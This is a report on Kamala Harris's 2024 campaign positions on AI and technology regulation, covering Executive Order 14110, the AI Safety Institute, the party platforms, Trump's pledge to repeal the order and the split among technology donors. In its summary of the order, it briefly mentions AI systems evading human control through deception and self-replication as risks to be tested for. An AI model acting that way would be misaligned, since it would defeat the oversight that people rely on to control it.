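# Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign positions on AI and technology regulation

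## Harris's record on AI before she became the nominee

Kamala Harris was US vice president from 2021 to 2025 and the Democratic candidate in the November 2024 presidential election, which she lost to Donald Trump. In office she had been one of the Biden administration's main voices on artificial intelligence (AI), but the subject took up little of her campaign. President Joe Biden withdrew on 21 July 2024, little over three months before the vote, and endorsed her, as Brookings noted in *How Harris and Trump differ on tech policy* (2024). Two days later she had the support of most convention delegates, but Scott Nover still wrote in *What Kamala Harris means for AI* that nobody knew which positions she would focus on. The best available evidence of her position on AI was what she had done and said as vice president, nearly all of it since the spring of 2023.

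### The company chiefs and the voluntary commitments

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. On 4 May 2023 Harris held a White House meeting with the heads of four companies that built such systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Biden "dropped by", according to the White House readout (2023). They discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to check that the systems were safe and worked, and how to protect them from attackers. The companies promised only to keep talking. In her *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023), Harris said that the private sector had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of its products, and that she and Biden would advance "potential new regulations" and support new legislation.

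In July she met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders. According to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting*, she rejected the "false choice" between innovation and protecting Americans, a phrase she continued to use.

The first concrete result came on 21 July 2023, when Biden hosted Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce a set of voluntary commitments. The fact sheet, which a policy database reproduces as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight. The companies would:

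- test systems for security risks before release, partly with independent experts
- share information about risks with governments, researchers and each other
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make a model work
- let outsiders find and report vulnerabilities
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks
- publish what their systems can and cannot do
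- research harms to society such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change

Some of these commitments are concrete, but others are little more than general aims. The fact sheet names no inspector or penalty, and it does not specify how much testing is enough or who the independent experts are. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed in September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

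### How Executive Order 14110 worked

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government. It can use powers Congress has already granted but cannot create new ones, and the next president can cancel it. Trump promised during the campaign to cancel Biden's order. He did so on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the US Code reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

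The part of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) that mattered most to AI developers directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports to the government from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks, which were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards.

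A definition based on what a model could do is hard to apply before the model exists, so the order set an interim threshold until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. The reporting requirement would cover any model trained using more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication), or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at that capacity, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though it would take longer in practice because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum.

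When Biden signed the order, this threshold was higher than the training compute of almost every model on the market. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, put most models then on the market at around 10^25 operations in a public interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank (*The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). The reporting requirement was therefore aimed at the next generation of models.

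Companies above the line had to tell the government about:

- training under way or planned, and how they were protecting it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were guarding them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency inside the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on how to run those tests. Until it did, companies had to report results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The interim wording covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so companies that had done little testing had few results to report. The reporting rules did not require anyone to get permission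 before training or releasing a model.

The order drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents certain powers over private industry for national defence. This was an unusual use of the act. The reporting duty went to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security because the bureau already handled that part of the act. At the end of July 2024, nine months after the signing, Kelly said the bureau's reporting rules were still not final.

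Gregory Allen, who interviewed her for CSIS, counted this as the order's only requirement for industry, though the order also told Commerce to propose rules under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models. Allen was broadly right, because most of the order assigns work to agencies. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and testing. The Energy Department had to build tools for checking whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and regulators of critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors every year. The White House's budget office was to set rules for the government's own use of AI, and Harris announced those rules in March 2024 (the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy* is the official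 summary).

### The London speech

On 1 November 2023, two days after the signing, Harris gave the speech people most often cite as her view of AI. She spoke at the US embassy in London, the day before she joined British prime minister Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. (Some accounts, including Nover's, place the speech at the summit itself.) The summit was about potential catastrophes from advanced AI. Harris aimed to define "AI safety" more broadly, according to a White House official's briefing note preserved by The American Presidency Project (2023).

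In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris first warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and "AI-formulated bio-weapons". She said such threats could "endanger the very existence of humanity", and called them profound and in need of global action. She then turned to harms that were already happening and that, to many people, "also feel existential". She gave the examples of an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, a family whose young father goes to prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy whose people cannot tell fact from fiction. She concluded that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals, communities and institutions.

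Harris's argument uses "existential" in two senses. An event that wrecks a person's life is existential for that person, but not in the sense the summit's organisers meant. Harris partly acknowledged the difference by saying that such harms "feel" existential. Her conclusion still holds, because a government can have a duty to deal with both kinds of harm whether or not they are alike. Harris did not say in the speech what to do when they compete for staff, money or attention in Congress.

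Both of her examples of existential threats also involve people misusing AI. She did not mention AI systems escaping human control, the scenario that worries many AI safety researchers most, although the order Biden had just signed included it in its definition of a dual-use model.

Listeners interpreted the speech differently, and its text supports both of the readings described here. Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, written for readers who follow AI policy closely, read it as a sign that Harris took catastrophic risks seriously. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, valued the speech for widening the discussion. She told the Associated Press that Harris "opened the aperture of the conversation", in a report carried by Fortune (2024).

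Harris described the voluntary commitments more bluntly than the fact sheets did, calling them a "minimum — minimum — baseline" and an initial step. Her reason was that without regulation and strong government oversight, "some technology companies choose to prioritize profit" over their customers' wellbeing, the safety of communities and the stability of democracies. She said history showed this but gave no example. She called for legislation "that strengthens AI safety without stifling innovation", but she named no bill and did not say what a new law should require. She noted that existing privacy and consumer protection laws already applied to AI companies. Congress passed no broad AI law before the campaign began, so the voluntary commitments remained most of what the government had from the companies.

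### What the AI Safety Institute could and could not do

Harris also announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in the speech, saying it would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), published the same day, AISI would be part of NIST, write guidelines and benchmarks, evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, and produce technical guidance that regulators might use. This role was more modest than that of a regulator with the power to pass or fail products, which Harris's wording could suggest.

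By July 2024, according to Kelly, AISI was building tests to run on new models before release, and all the leading developers had agreed to work with it on them. It had a consortium of 280 companies and other organisations, and had just published draft advice on preventing the misuse of powerful models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. Because smaller models were improving quickly, AISI did not want to depend on the 10^26 threshold, so it looked for new capabilities as well as size.

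AISI had no power of its own to make a company submit a model for testing, follow its advice or hold back a release. "We're not a regulatory organization," Kelly told CSIS. A different bureau was responsible for the order's reporting rules. AISI did have indirect leverage. In Allen's example, a bank's technology chief could read the guidance and ask an AI supplier to show that it was following it.

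### How much of this was Harris's own work

Parts of the press gave Harris the unofficial title of "AI czar", Washington slang for someone who coordinates a policy across many agencies. The Washington Examiner's *Kamala Harris as AI czar is 'fitting'* (2023) reported that she had been "named" to the role, and TelecomLive's *A Kamala Harris presidency could mean more of the same* treated the title as an actual job. In Digital Planet's *If Kamala Harris Was the Czar of Anything, It Would Be AI* (2024), Bhaskar Chakravorti made the fullest case that she shaped the policy, but conceded that she never officially held the post.

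Her claim is strongest on the voluntary commitments. In FedScoop's *Harris likely to combine Biden AI policies with Silicon Valley-informed approach*, two people with direct knowledge of White House operations said that she and her office had led the effort to get them. FedScoop also noted that Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, had told the New York Times that the commitments were her idea. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025) instead credits Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, with leading the work that produced both the commitments and the order. These sources all had reasons to be generous. FedScoop's spoke as Harris was becoming the nominee, and Common Sense Media was announcing Reed's hiring. Both accounts can be true if Harris proposed the commitments and pressed the companies while Reed ran the wider effort.

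There is less evidence of Harris's role in the executive order. An Associated Press account in Fortune (2023) describes Biden and his aides finalising it in an Oval Office meeting. Harris's technology adviser, Ami Fields-Meyer, developed its measures to protect vulnerable people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ami Fields-Meyer*, so her office contributed to the text. Axios (2024) credited Harris herself with a major role in the order's "rollout", which refers to presenting the order rather than writing it.

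Outside analysts were also unsure how much of the administration's AI work was hers. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told FedScoop that her share was "not necessarily entirely clear", and guessed that she led the meetings with executives because she already knew Silicon Valley from her career in California. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Biden looks to preserve tech, cyber legacy with veto threat*, also found it hard to say which policies were hers, but thought she had probably been more active than Biden in forming them. Her campaign did little to promote her work on AI, and the biography page on its website did not mention it when Chakravorti looked that August.

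## What Harris and the Democratic Party proposed

Harris said little about AI in her campaign and hardly mentioned its dangers. In her speeches and policy book, she treated it mainly as an industry in which the United States should stay ahead of China. The Democratic Party's platform, a non-binding statement of aims adopted at its convention, had a fuller AI programme, but the party's committees wrote it for a second Biden term.

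### What she said in her speeches

Harris accepted the nomination in Chicago on 22 August 2024. She promised to "lead the world into the future on space and artificial intelligence", and said that America, not China, would win the competition for the 21st century. She said nothing else about AI, and GZERO Media's *What do Democrats want for AI?* noted that the rest of the convention had little on it either.

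In her debate with Trump on 10 September, Harris mentioned AI once, in an answer about China. She accused him of letting American chips go to China and help modernise its military, and said the United States should invest in its own technology to win the race in AI and quantum computing.

On 22 September, Harris spoke to donors at a fundraiser on Wall Street. According to the White House transcript, she promised to "encourage innovative technologies like AI and digital assets while protecting consumers and investors". (Digital assets are cryptocurrencies and similar holdings.) She then promised "consistent and transparent rules of the road" for business. She did not otherwise mention AI in the 25-minute speech.

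This was the closest she came to discussing AI regulation in any of these appearances, but the connection was weak. Protecting investors is a natural promise for cryptocurrency, where people can lose their savings to fraud, and protecting consumers could cover a faulty or deceptive AI product. Neither phrase obviously covers the AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons she had warned about in London ten months earlier.

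Three days later she gave a long economic speech at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. She described an "opportunity economy" with three pillars: lower costs, support for innovation and small businesses, and leadership in the industries of the future. Under the third pillar, she said the United States would "remain dominant in AI and quantum computing, blockchain and other emerging technologies", according to the White House transcript. Harris also said that companies had to play by the rules and that she would hold them accountable if they didn't. Her examples were banks, health care companies and a for-profit college that she had pursued as California's attorney general, and she didn't name a technology company.

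Harris became somewhat more specific about digital assets in October, when her economic plan for Black men included a regulatory framework to protect cryptocurrency owners.

Harris gave no indication in the four appearances in August and September that she had ever worked on AI safety. She did not mention the voluntary commitments, Executive Order 14110 or the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), although she had announced AISI herself. She also dropped her phrase about the "full spectrum" of AI risk.

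### What was in the policy book

The Harris campaign gave more detail in *A New Way Forward for the Middle Class*, an 82-page book of economic plans it published in late September. Nearly all of its material on AI is on two pages of the chapter about industry.

Harris proposed America Forward, an industrial strategy built on tax credits. The credits would have cut taxes for companies that invested and created jobs in industries she considered strategic, including steel, biotechnology, semiconductors, aerospace, clean energy and "new data centers for AI". Companies would have received more for investing in established manufacturing, farming and energy communities, especially if they rebuilt an existing plant. The credits would also have rewarded companies that worked with unions to protect jobs from automation, or that planned to hire existing workers at similar wages.

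The campaign wanted companies to meet conditions on labour in return for public money, but it attached no condition about how carefully an AI company tested its models.

The campaign wrote that the credit would "invest tens of billions" of dollars. Press reports in September put the cost at about $100 billion. Neither figure shows how much would have gone to AI, one of many industries on the list.

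Harris also proposed to expand the National AI Research Resource and make it permanent. This programme, then a government pilot, gives researchers and start-ups access to computing power, data and software that they could not otherwise afford. The campaign said it wanted to make sure the United States led China in AI. It called the plan a "historic investment" but gave no amount. The plan could also have helped safety researchers at universities, who need computing power too, but the campaign did not make that argument.

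The book's one sentence on Executive Order 14110 states that Harris would continue its commitments to strengthen innovation and competitiveness, protect workers and consumers, and develop a skilled federal AI workforce. These are all in the order, but the campaign left out the order's first principle, that AI must be safe and secure.

The omission may matter less than it seems, because if Harris meant to keep the whole order, she would have kept its reporting requirement for developers of the largest models. That would have been the book's most important consequence for AI safety, though the sentence it comes from doesn't mention safety.

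Elsewhere in the book, the campaign credited Harris with tie-breaking votes in the Senate, lawsuits against drug companies and work on medical debt, but it did not mention the voluntary commitments or AISI.

The policy document's firmest proposal about software is in its housing chapter and does not use the term AI. Large landlords were using shared pricing tools that recommended rents. One company that sold such a tool had boasted that few landlords would be willing to raise rents by double digits in a month if they did it by hand. Harris called this algorithmic price fixing and asked Congress to pass the Preventing the Algorithmic Facilitation of Rental Housing Cartels Act, which would make the practice illegal under antitrust law. She offered no comparably specific and enforceable proposal for advanced AI models.

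### California's AI safety bill

A bill in Harris's home state of California gave her an occasion to take a position on binding regulation. SB 1047, which the legislature passed at the end of August, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them over severe harm. California Democrats disagreed about the bill. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

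Harris did not mention SB 1047 in New York or Pittsburgh, while Newsom was still deciding whether to sign it, and her policy book does not mention it either. Her silence does not imply that she opposed it. Both sides could have quoted her London call for a law that made AI safer without stifling innovation, because supporters thought the bill met that description and opponents thought it would stifle innovation.

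### A platform for a different candidate

The Democratic platform has much more on AI, but it is weak evidence of what Harris herself wanted. Its drafting committee met on 11 July and the full platform committee on 16 July, according to the Democratic National Committee's convention report (2024). Biden withdrew on 21 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Kamala Harris fits with a Democratic platform* (2024) reports 287 mentions of Biden in the document's 92 pages.

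Democratic delegates approved the party's platform on Monday 19 August with its references to Biden's "second term" still in place, according to WHYY's *Democrats approve a platform that mentions Biden's 'second term'* (2024). The AI section's promise to keep advocating "the safe and secure development of AI" also begins "During President Biden's second term", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Broadband, CHIPS Act, Green Energy, Other Tech Issues in Democratic Platform*. The Japan Times (2024) noted that the platform gave no details of Harris's views on key issues.

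The Democratic platform is still some evidence of Harris's positions, because she was vice president in the administration whose plans it described and she never disowned it. A reader can be fairly confident about positions that also appear in her policy book, such as building on Executive Order 14110. Promises that appear only in the platform, such as money for the AI Safety Institute, show only what her party had adopted.

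The platform mentions AI in at least seven sentences, more than the three mentions GZERO Media found. One, in the economic chapter, lists AI among "the defining fields of the future". Broadband Breakfast and the Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) quote the other six between them.

### What the AI planks would have required

Miller and Iyer (2024) listed the platform's technology proposals in *US Election*, written for the news site Tech Policy Press. The table sorts the main AI proposals into spending, voluntary guidance, and binding regulation.

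| Proposal | Type | What it would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| More money for AISI | Spending on guidance | AISI writes guidelines, tests and best practices, with no duty on companies to use them |
| Funding for research that advances AI safety | Spending | Grants and government research |
| Faster hiring of AI specialists and training of scientists | Spending | More expertise inside and outside government |
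| Less bias in justice, health care, education and housing | Mostly guidance | Builds on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document without legal force |
| Careful testing and buying of AI by federal agencies | Binding on agencies | Affects companies mainly when they sell to the government |
| A ban on voice impersonation | Binding regulation | Needs a new law or an agency rule |
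| Stronger legal protection for victims of sexual deepfakes | Binding regulation | Builds on a right to sue that Congress created in 2022 |
| A voice for workers in how employers use AI, and a fair share of the gains | Unclear | No method given |
| Action against algorithmic discrimination across the economy | Unclear | Could mean enforcing existing civil rights law or passing a new one |
| Stronger protections in health care, finance, education, housing and transport | Unclear | Could mean rules or advice from each sector's regulator |

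The clearest proposals for binding rules on private conduct covered fake voices and fake sexual images. Both were already causing people serious harm, and both are relatively easy to define in law. The party proposed research and guidance to address models that might help someone build a weapon.

In a letter to delegates that the Democratic National Committee printed with the platform, the platform committee's chairs wrote that the platform "establishes new high standards for AI safety". This overstated its effect, since a party platform cannot establish standards and this one promised money to an institute that would write voluntary ones.

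Democrats were more willing to propose binding law elsewhere in technology policy. As Miller and Iyer set out, they wanted Congress to:

- stop large technology companies from collecting children's and teenagers' personal data, and ban targeted advertising to children
- put stricter limits on the collection of everyone's personal data, and update the law that protects electronic communications and location information
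- let users move their data between services, and make competing services work together
- stop large platforms from giving their own products an unfair advantage
- reform Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, so that platforms "take responsibility for the content they share"

The Democratic platform does not include the text of any of these laws, and some would be very hard to write. Changing Section 230, for example, could lead online platforms to remove lawful posts to avoid lawsuits. But the party was at least asking Congress to impose binding duties on companies.

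### The missing enforcement

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted safety requirements in law, praised the platform's language, including the statement that AI holds "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" and the call to "act now and act fast". But it objected that the party then relied on voluntary guidelines and best practices. A company could ignore the guidelines if it found them expensive or inconvenient.

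The best defense of the Democrats' approach is that the government needed to know how to test a model before it could require companies to pass a test. AISI was still building its tests in the summer of 2024. A law requiring models to be "safe" would have left developers and courts guessing what that meant, and a law with detailed technical standards might have locked in the wrong ones. Funding AISI was a sensible way to learn how to test models. Democrats also planned to build on an executive order that already had a reporting requirement.

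This is a good argument for funding AISI first, but a weaker one for leaving out everything else. The Center for AI Policy had the stronger case. Congress could have required developers to give AISI access to their models before release, or to publish their safety plans, without deciding what counts as a pass. The platform also set no date or condition for moving from guidance to law. And if Harris was right in London about companies that put profit first, the companies that most needed rules were also the most likely to ignore voluntary guidance.

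### Why she said so little

The short campaign explains why Harris had no elaborate new AI policy, but not why she hardly mentioned the Biden administration's existing one. She had 107 days between Biden's withdrawal and the election, and she had to choose a running mate, hold a convention and prepare for a debate. In that time the campaign still wrote ten pages on housing, with tax credits, named bills and a target of three million new homes. It could have written a page on AI safety, particularly since the Biden administration had already done most of the policy work.

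Tech Policy Press and YouGov surveyed 1,161 US voters from 24 to 26 July 2024, just after Biden withdrew from the race. Miller and Iyer reported that 61% wanted the government to regulate AI more and 8% wanted it to regulate AI less. By comparison, 51% wanted more regulation of cryptocurrency and 42% wanted more regulation of social media. Among Democrats, 72% supported more AI regulation, as did 52% of Republicans.

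The poll measured people's preferences on AI, but not how much they cared about it compared with rent or abortion. It therefore does not establish that Harris missed an easy opportunity, even though the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. Miller and Iyer thought technology policy was unlikely to bring many people to the polls or change their votes, and a candidate in a close race has good reason to spend her time on subjects that do. Harris's policy book fits this explanation well, because it is almost entirely about the cost of living and presents AI as a source of jobs.

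The poll also left "regulation" undefined, so the 61% could include people worried about deepfakes, lost jobs or human extinction.

Donor influence is the hardest explanation to test. Harris was raising money from technology investors and executives, many of whom disliked the prospect of new rules, and she promised at a fundraiser to encourage AI and digital assets. The same promise then appeared almost word for word in her policy book. This is consistent with an effort to reassure donors, but also with her staff having written the line for the book and Harris trying it out in a speech a few days early. A month before, in a convention speech to a national television audience, she had already talked about AI purely in terms of leadership. Donors may well have influenced how she talked about AI in September, but voters' indifference is enough to explain why she talked about it so little.

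## The Trump campaign's pledge and the split among technology donors

Donald Trump's one firm promise about AI in the 2024 campaign was to cancel Executive Order 14110. He made it at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023, a month after Biden signed the order. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he also claimed that Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, had used AI to censor political speech. Trump promised that on his first day back in office he would cancel the order and outlaw using AI "to censor the speech of American citizens".

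Trump promised in one sentence to cancel Executive Order 14110 and to stop censorship, but the two promises had little to do with each other. The order gave nobody the power to take down speech, so cancelling it would not have stopped the censorship he described.

The Republican Party (2024) included the repeal in its platform, dated 8 July. TIME misdated the adoption to 8 June. Broadband Breakfast's *GOP 2024 Platform Talks Tech* reported that the platform committee approved the text in July. Convention delegates adopted it a week later.

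Republicans devoted two sentences of their 2024 platform to AI. They promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order, which they said "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" in its place. The platform's cryptocurrency section is more specific, with promises to protect Bitcoin mining, let people hold their own digital assets and oppose a central bank digital currency.

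The platform did not specify what would replace the order. Republicans did not mention AISI or say whether developers of the largest models would still have to report their safety tests. The Trump campaign did not answer requests for more detail from TIME or the Associated Press, whose report Fortune carried.

Trump's own remarks left the matter unclear. In a Fox Business interview in February 2024, he called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" and "so scary", mainly because of fake videos. He mentioned AI once in his 92-minute convention speech, saying it would need enormous amounts of electricity.

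### The arguments over repeal

Supporters of repeal objected first to how Biden had made the policy. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, said the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". This is a reasonable complaint about the reporting requirement, which rested on an unusual use of the Defense Production Act. It is weaker against the rest of the order, which mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. Presidents routinely issue such orders, and Trump had signed two on AI in his first term.

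They also argued that the order would hurt small companies. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order forced officials to create "new, complex burdens on small businesses and innovators". JD Vance, Trump's running mate and a former venture capitalist, said at a Senate hearing in July that overregulation would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have".

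The order itself had little effect on small companies. Its main requirement for industry applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would have cost roughly $100 million in computing at 2024 prices. The argument that it burdened small companies gets stronger over time, because computing becomes cheaper and more companies would eventually cross a fixed threshold. Agencies could also have used the order as a starting point for stricter rules. Both concerns could be addressed by changing the threshold or limiting the agencies, without repealing the whole order.

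The complaint about "Radical Leftwing ideas" is harder to assess because the platform doesn't identify any. It probably refers to the order's measures against algorithmic discrimination. Someone who thought those measures would push companies to build politically slanted chatbots had a reason to remove them, but not to remove the reporting of tests for biological weapons. Ami Fields-Meyer, Harris's former technology adviser, similarly told TIME that Americans should worry if the campaign thought national security safeguards were radical liberal ideas.

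Other critics of repeal feared losing the government's only general AI policy. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said repeal would "feel like going back to ground zero". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute worried that Trump would scrap the order before it had time to work.

They were right that Congress was unlikely to fill the gap. It had more than 80 AI bills before it, but none was likely to pass soon, according to TIME. Still, "ground zero" was an exaggeration. The Commerce Department had not finished its reporting rules, and leading AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share safety information voluntarily. By July the order had also produced guidance on the government's own use of AI and a final rule on discrimination by AI in health programmes, according to Defense One (2024). Cancelling the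 order would not by itself undo the final rule, because the agency would have to withdraw it through its own process.

Both sides also argued about China. Szabo warned that overregulation would hand America's technological lead to China. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, gave TIME a poll in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. The result shows that voters liked caution in general, but not necessarily this order, which most of them had probably never heard of.

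### Why some investors chose Trump

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI and cryptocurrency. On 16 July 2024 they explained on their podcast why they were backing Trump, and Fortune (2024) grouped their reasons under taxes, AI and crypto.

They objected to Biden's proposed minimum tax of 25% on people worth more than $100 million. The tax would have counted unrealised gains, meaning increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold. An investor could have owed tax on shares in a start-up that later failed.

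On crypto, they objected to lawsuits and investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission under its chair, Gary Gensler. They said they had asked to meet Gensler at least half a dozen times but never got a meeting.

On AI, Andreessen criticised the order's computing threshold and warned against "onerous regulations" while China moved ahead. In December 2023, Horowitz had already attacked attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D" (FLOPs are the operations the threshold counted) and promised to support like-minded candidates. On the podcast he read out the Republican promise to repeal the order and said it sounded like a good plan. He added that he and Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner.

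Many investors also resented limits on mergers, because they often make their money when a bigger company buys a start-up. Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, had made such purchases harder. Reuters' *Two billionaire Harris donors hope she will fire FTC Chair Lina Khan* noted that Vance admired Khan, so it was uncertain whether Trump would take a different approach.

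No one can say how much of the two men's support came from AI policy alone. Apart from Biden's order on AI, they had strong financial reasons to oppose him on taxes and crypto. In October, Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would also donate to Harris, because she was a friend.

AI regulation explains even less of the support Trump received from some other backers. David Sacks, an investor who hosted a San Francisco fundraiser for Trump in June, endorsed him, citing the economy, foreign policy, the border and the criminal cases against Trump. Trump said on a podcast that month that the "tech guys" in California had given him $12 million. Elon Musk, who became Trump's largest donor, publicly supported California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill stricter than anything in Biden's order.

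### Andreessen's account of his meetings

After the election, Andreessen gave a more dramatic reason for endorsing Trump. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that, in a meeting that spring, Biden officials had said a few large companies would control AI under close government supervision and nobody should bother to found AI start-ups. "It's going to be two or three companies," he recalled them saying, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*.

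Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss much the same in December 2024. Her outlet, The Free Press, disclosed that he and his wife had been small early investors in it.

Andreessen did not say which officials had told him this. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes a July podcast in which he and Horowitz listed officials they had met, including Biden's chief of staff Jeff Zients, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The podcast also included a story about officials who compared controlling AI to classifying parts of physics, so at least part of Andreessen's complaint predated Trump's victory. But the claim about two or three companies reached a wide audience only later.

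Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had been in meetings with the administration and other companies, disputed the account and said he had heard of no such plan, according to TechCrunch. He is not neutral, since OpenAI would presumably have been one of the two or three companies. He may also have attended different meetings.

The administration's public actions also fit poorly with Andreessen's story. The order required reports but not licences. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and many start-ups depend on. The FTC was also investigating partnerships between the largest technology companies and AI developers. An official may well have said something like what Andreessen remembers, perhaps as a prediction about how expensive AI would become, but there is no good evidence that the administration had adopted it as a plan.

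In March 2026 Sacks, by then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed Andreessen's account, writing "True" in a post quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group. He added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. Sacks had not worked in the Biden administration, and where its staff later found jobs is not evidence of what they told Andreessen.

Techdirt argued that the investors really wanted access and power. The investors had complained that they could not meet Biden or Gensler, and they seemed delighted that Trump had dined with them. Access surely mattered, but investors seek it largely to change policy, so the desire for access is a poor alternative explanation to the reasons they gave. Andreessen Horowitz did gain access, and Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*, describe the firm as a key adviser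 to White House officials and Republican congressional staff.

### How the largest AI companies saw the order

The companies most affected by Biden's order made little public effort to stop it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "another critical step forward" when Biden signed it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic went further than the order required by agreeing to give AISI access to major new models before and after release.

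The order required little of incumbents beyond what they had already promised, which is a simpler explanation for their acceptance than the one Vance would have given, that incumbents like rules because they can afford them. Their acceptance also had limits. NetChoice, a trade group whose members included Google, Meta and Amazon, welcomed repeal. Not every member necessarily agreed, but those companies did not campaign to save the order.

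Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, saw "a lot of similarity" between the AI policies of the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. The comparison was fair for standards and government use of AI, but Trump had never asked developers to report on their models.

### What Harris's donors wanted

Harris also had many wealthy supporters in technology. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had given $7 million in 2024 to a leading political action committee backing Democrats, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024). Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, gave $7 million to a group supporting Harris in the days after Biden withdrew.

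On 31 July more than 100 venture capitalists, under the name VCs for Kamala, published a pledge to vote for Harris. They included Hoffman, the early Google investor Ron Conway, the early OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla and the entrepreneur Mark Cuban. The signatories presented themselves as pro-business and argued that their industry depended on democracy and trustworthy institutions, but they made no demand about AI.

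Khosla and Andreessen argued publicly about open-weight AI models in March 2024. Khosla thought frontier models were too dangerous to release this way because China could use them. But most of the public lobbying by Harris's donors was about tax and competition.

They had some success on tax. In early September Harris proposed a top capital gains rate of 28%, well below the 39.6% Biden had proposed. That month Cuban said, based on his talks with her team, that the tax on unrealised gains would not happen. Harris had endorsed that tax along with the others in Biden's budget and did not publicly withdraw her support, so donors who opposed it had to rely on Cuban's word that it would be dropped.

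### The dispute over Lina Khan

Hoffman started the argument over the FTC on 25 July 2024, four days after Biden left the race, when he told CNN that Khan was "not helping America" and that he hoped Harris would replace her. Quartz quoted him as saying, "Antitrust is fine. Waging war is not." The next day Barry Diller, chairman of the media company IAC, called Khan "a dope" on CNBC and said he would lobby Harris to remove her, according to Drop Site News.

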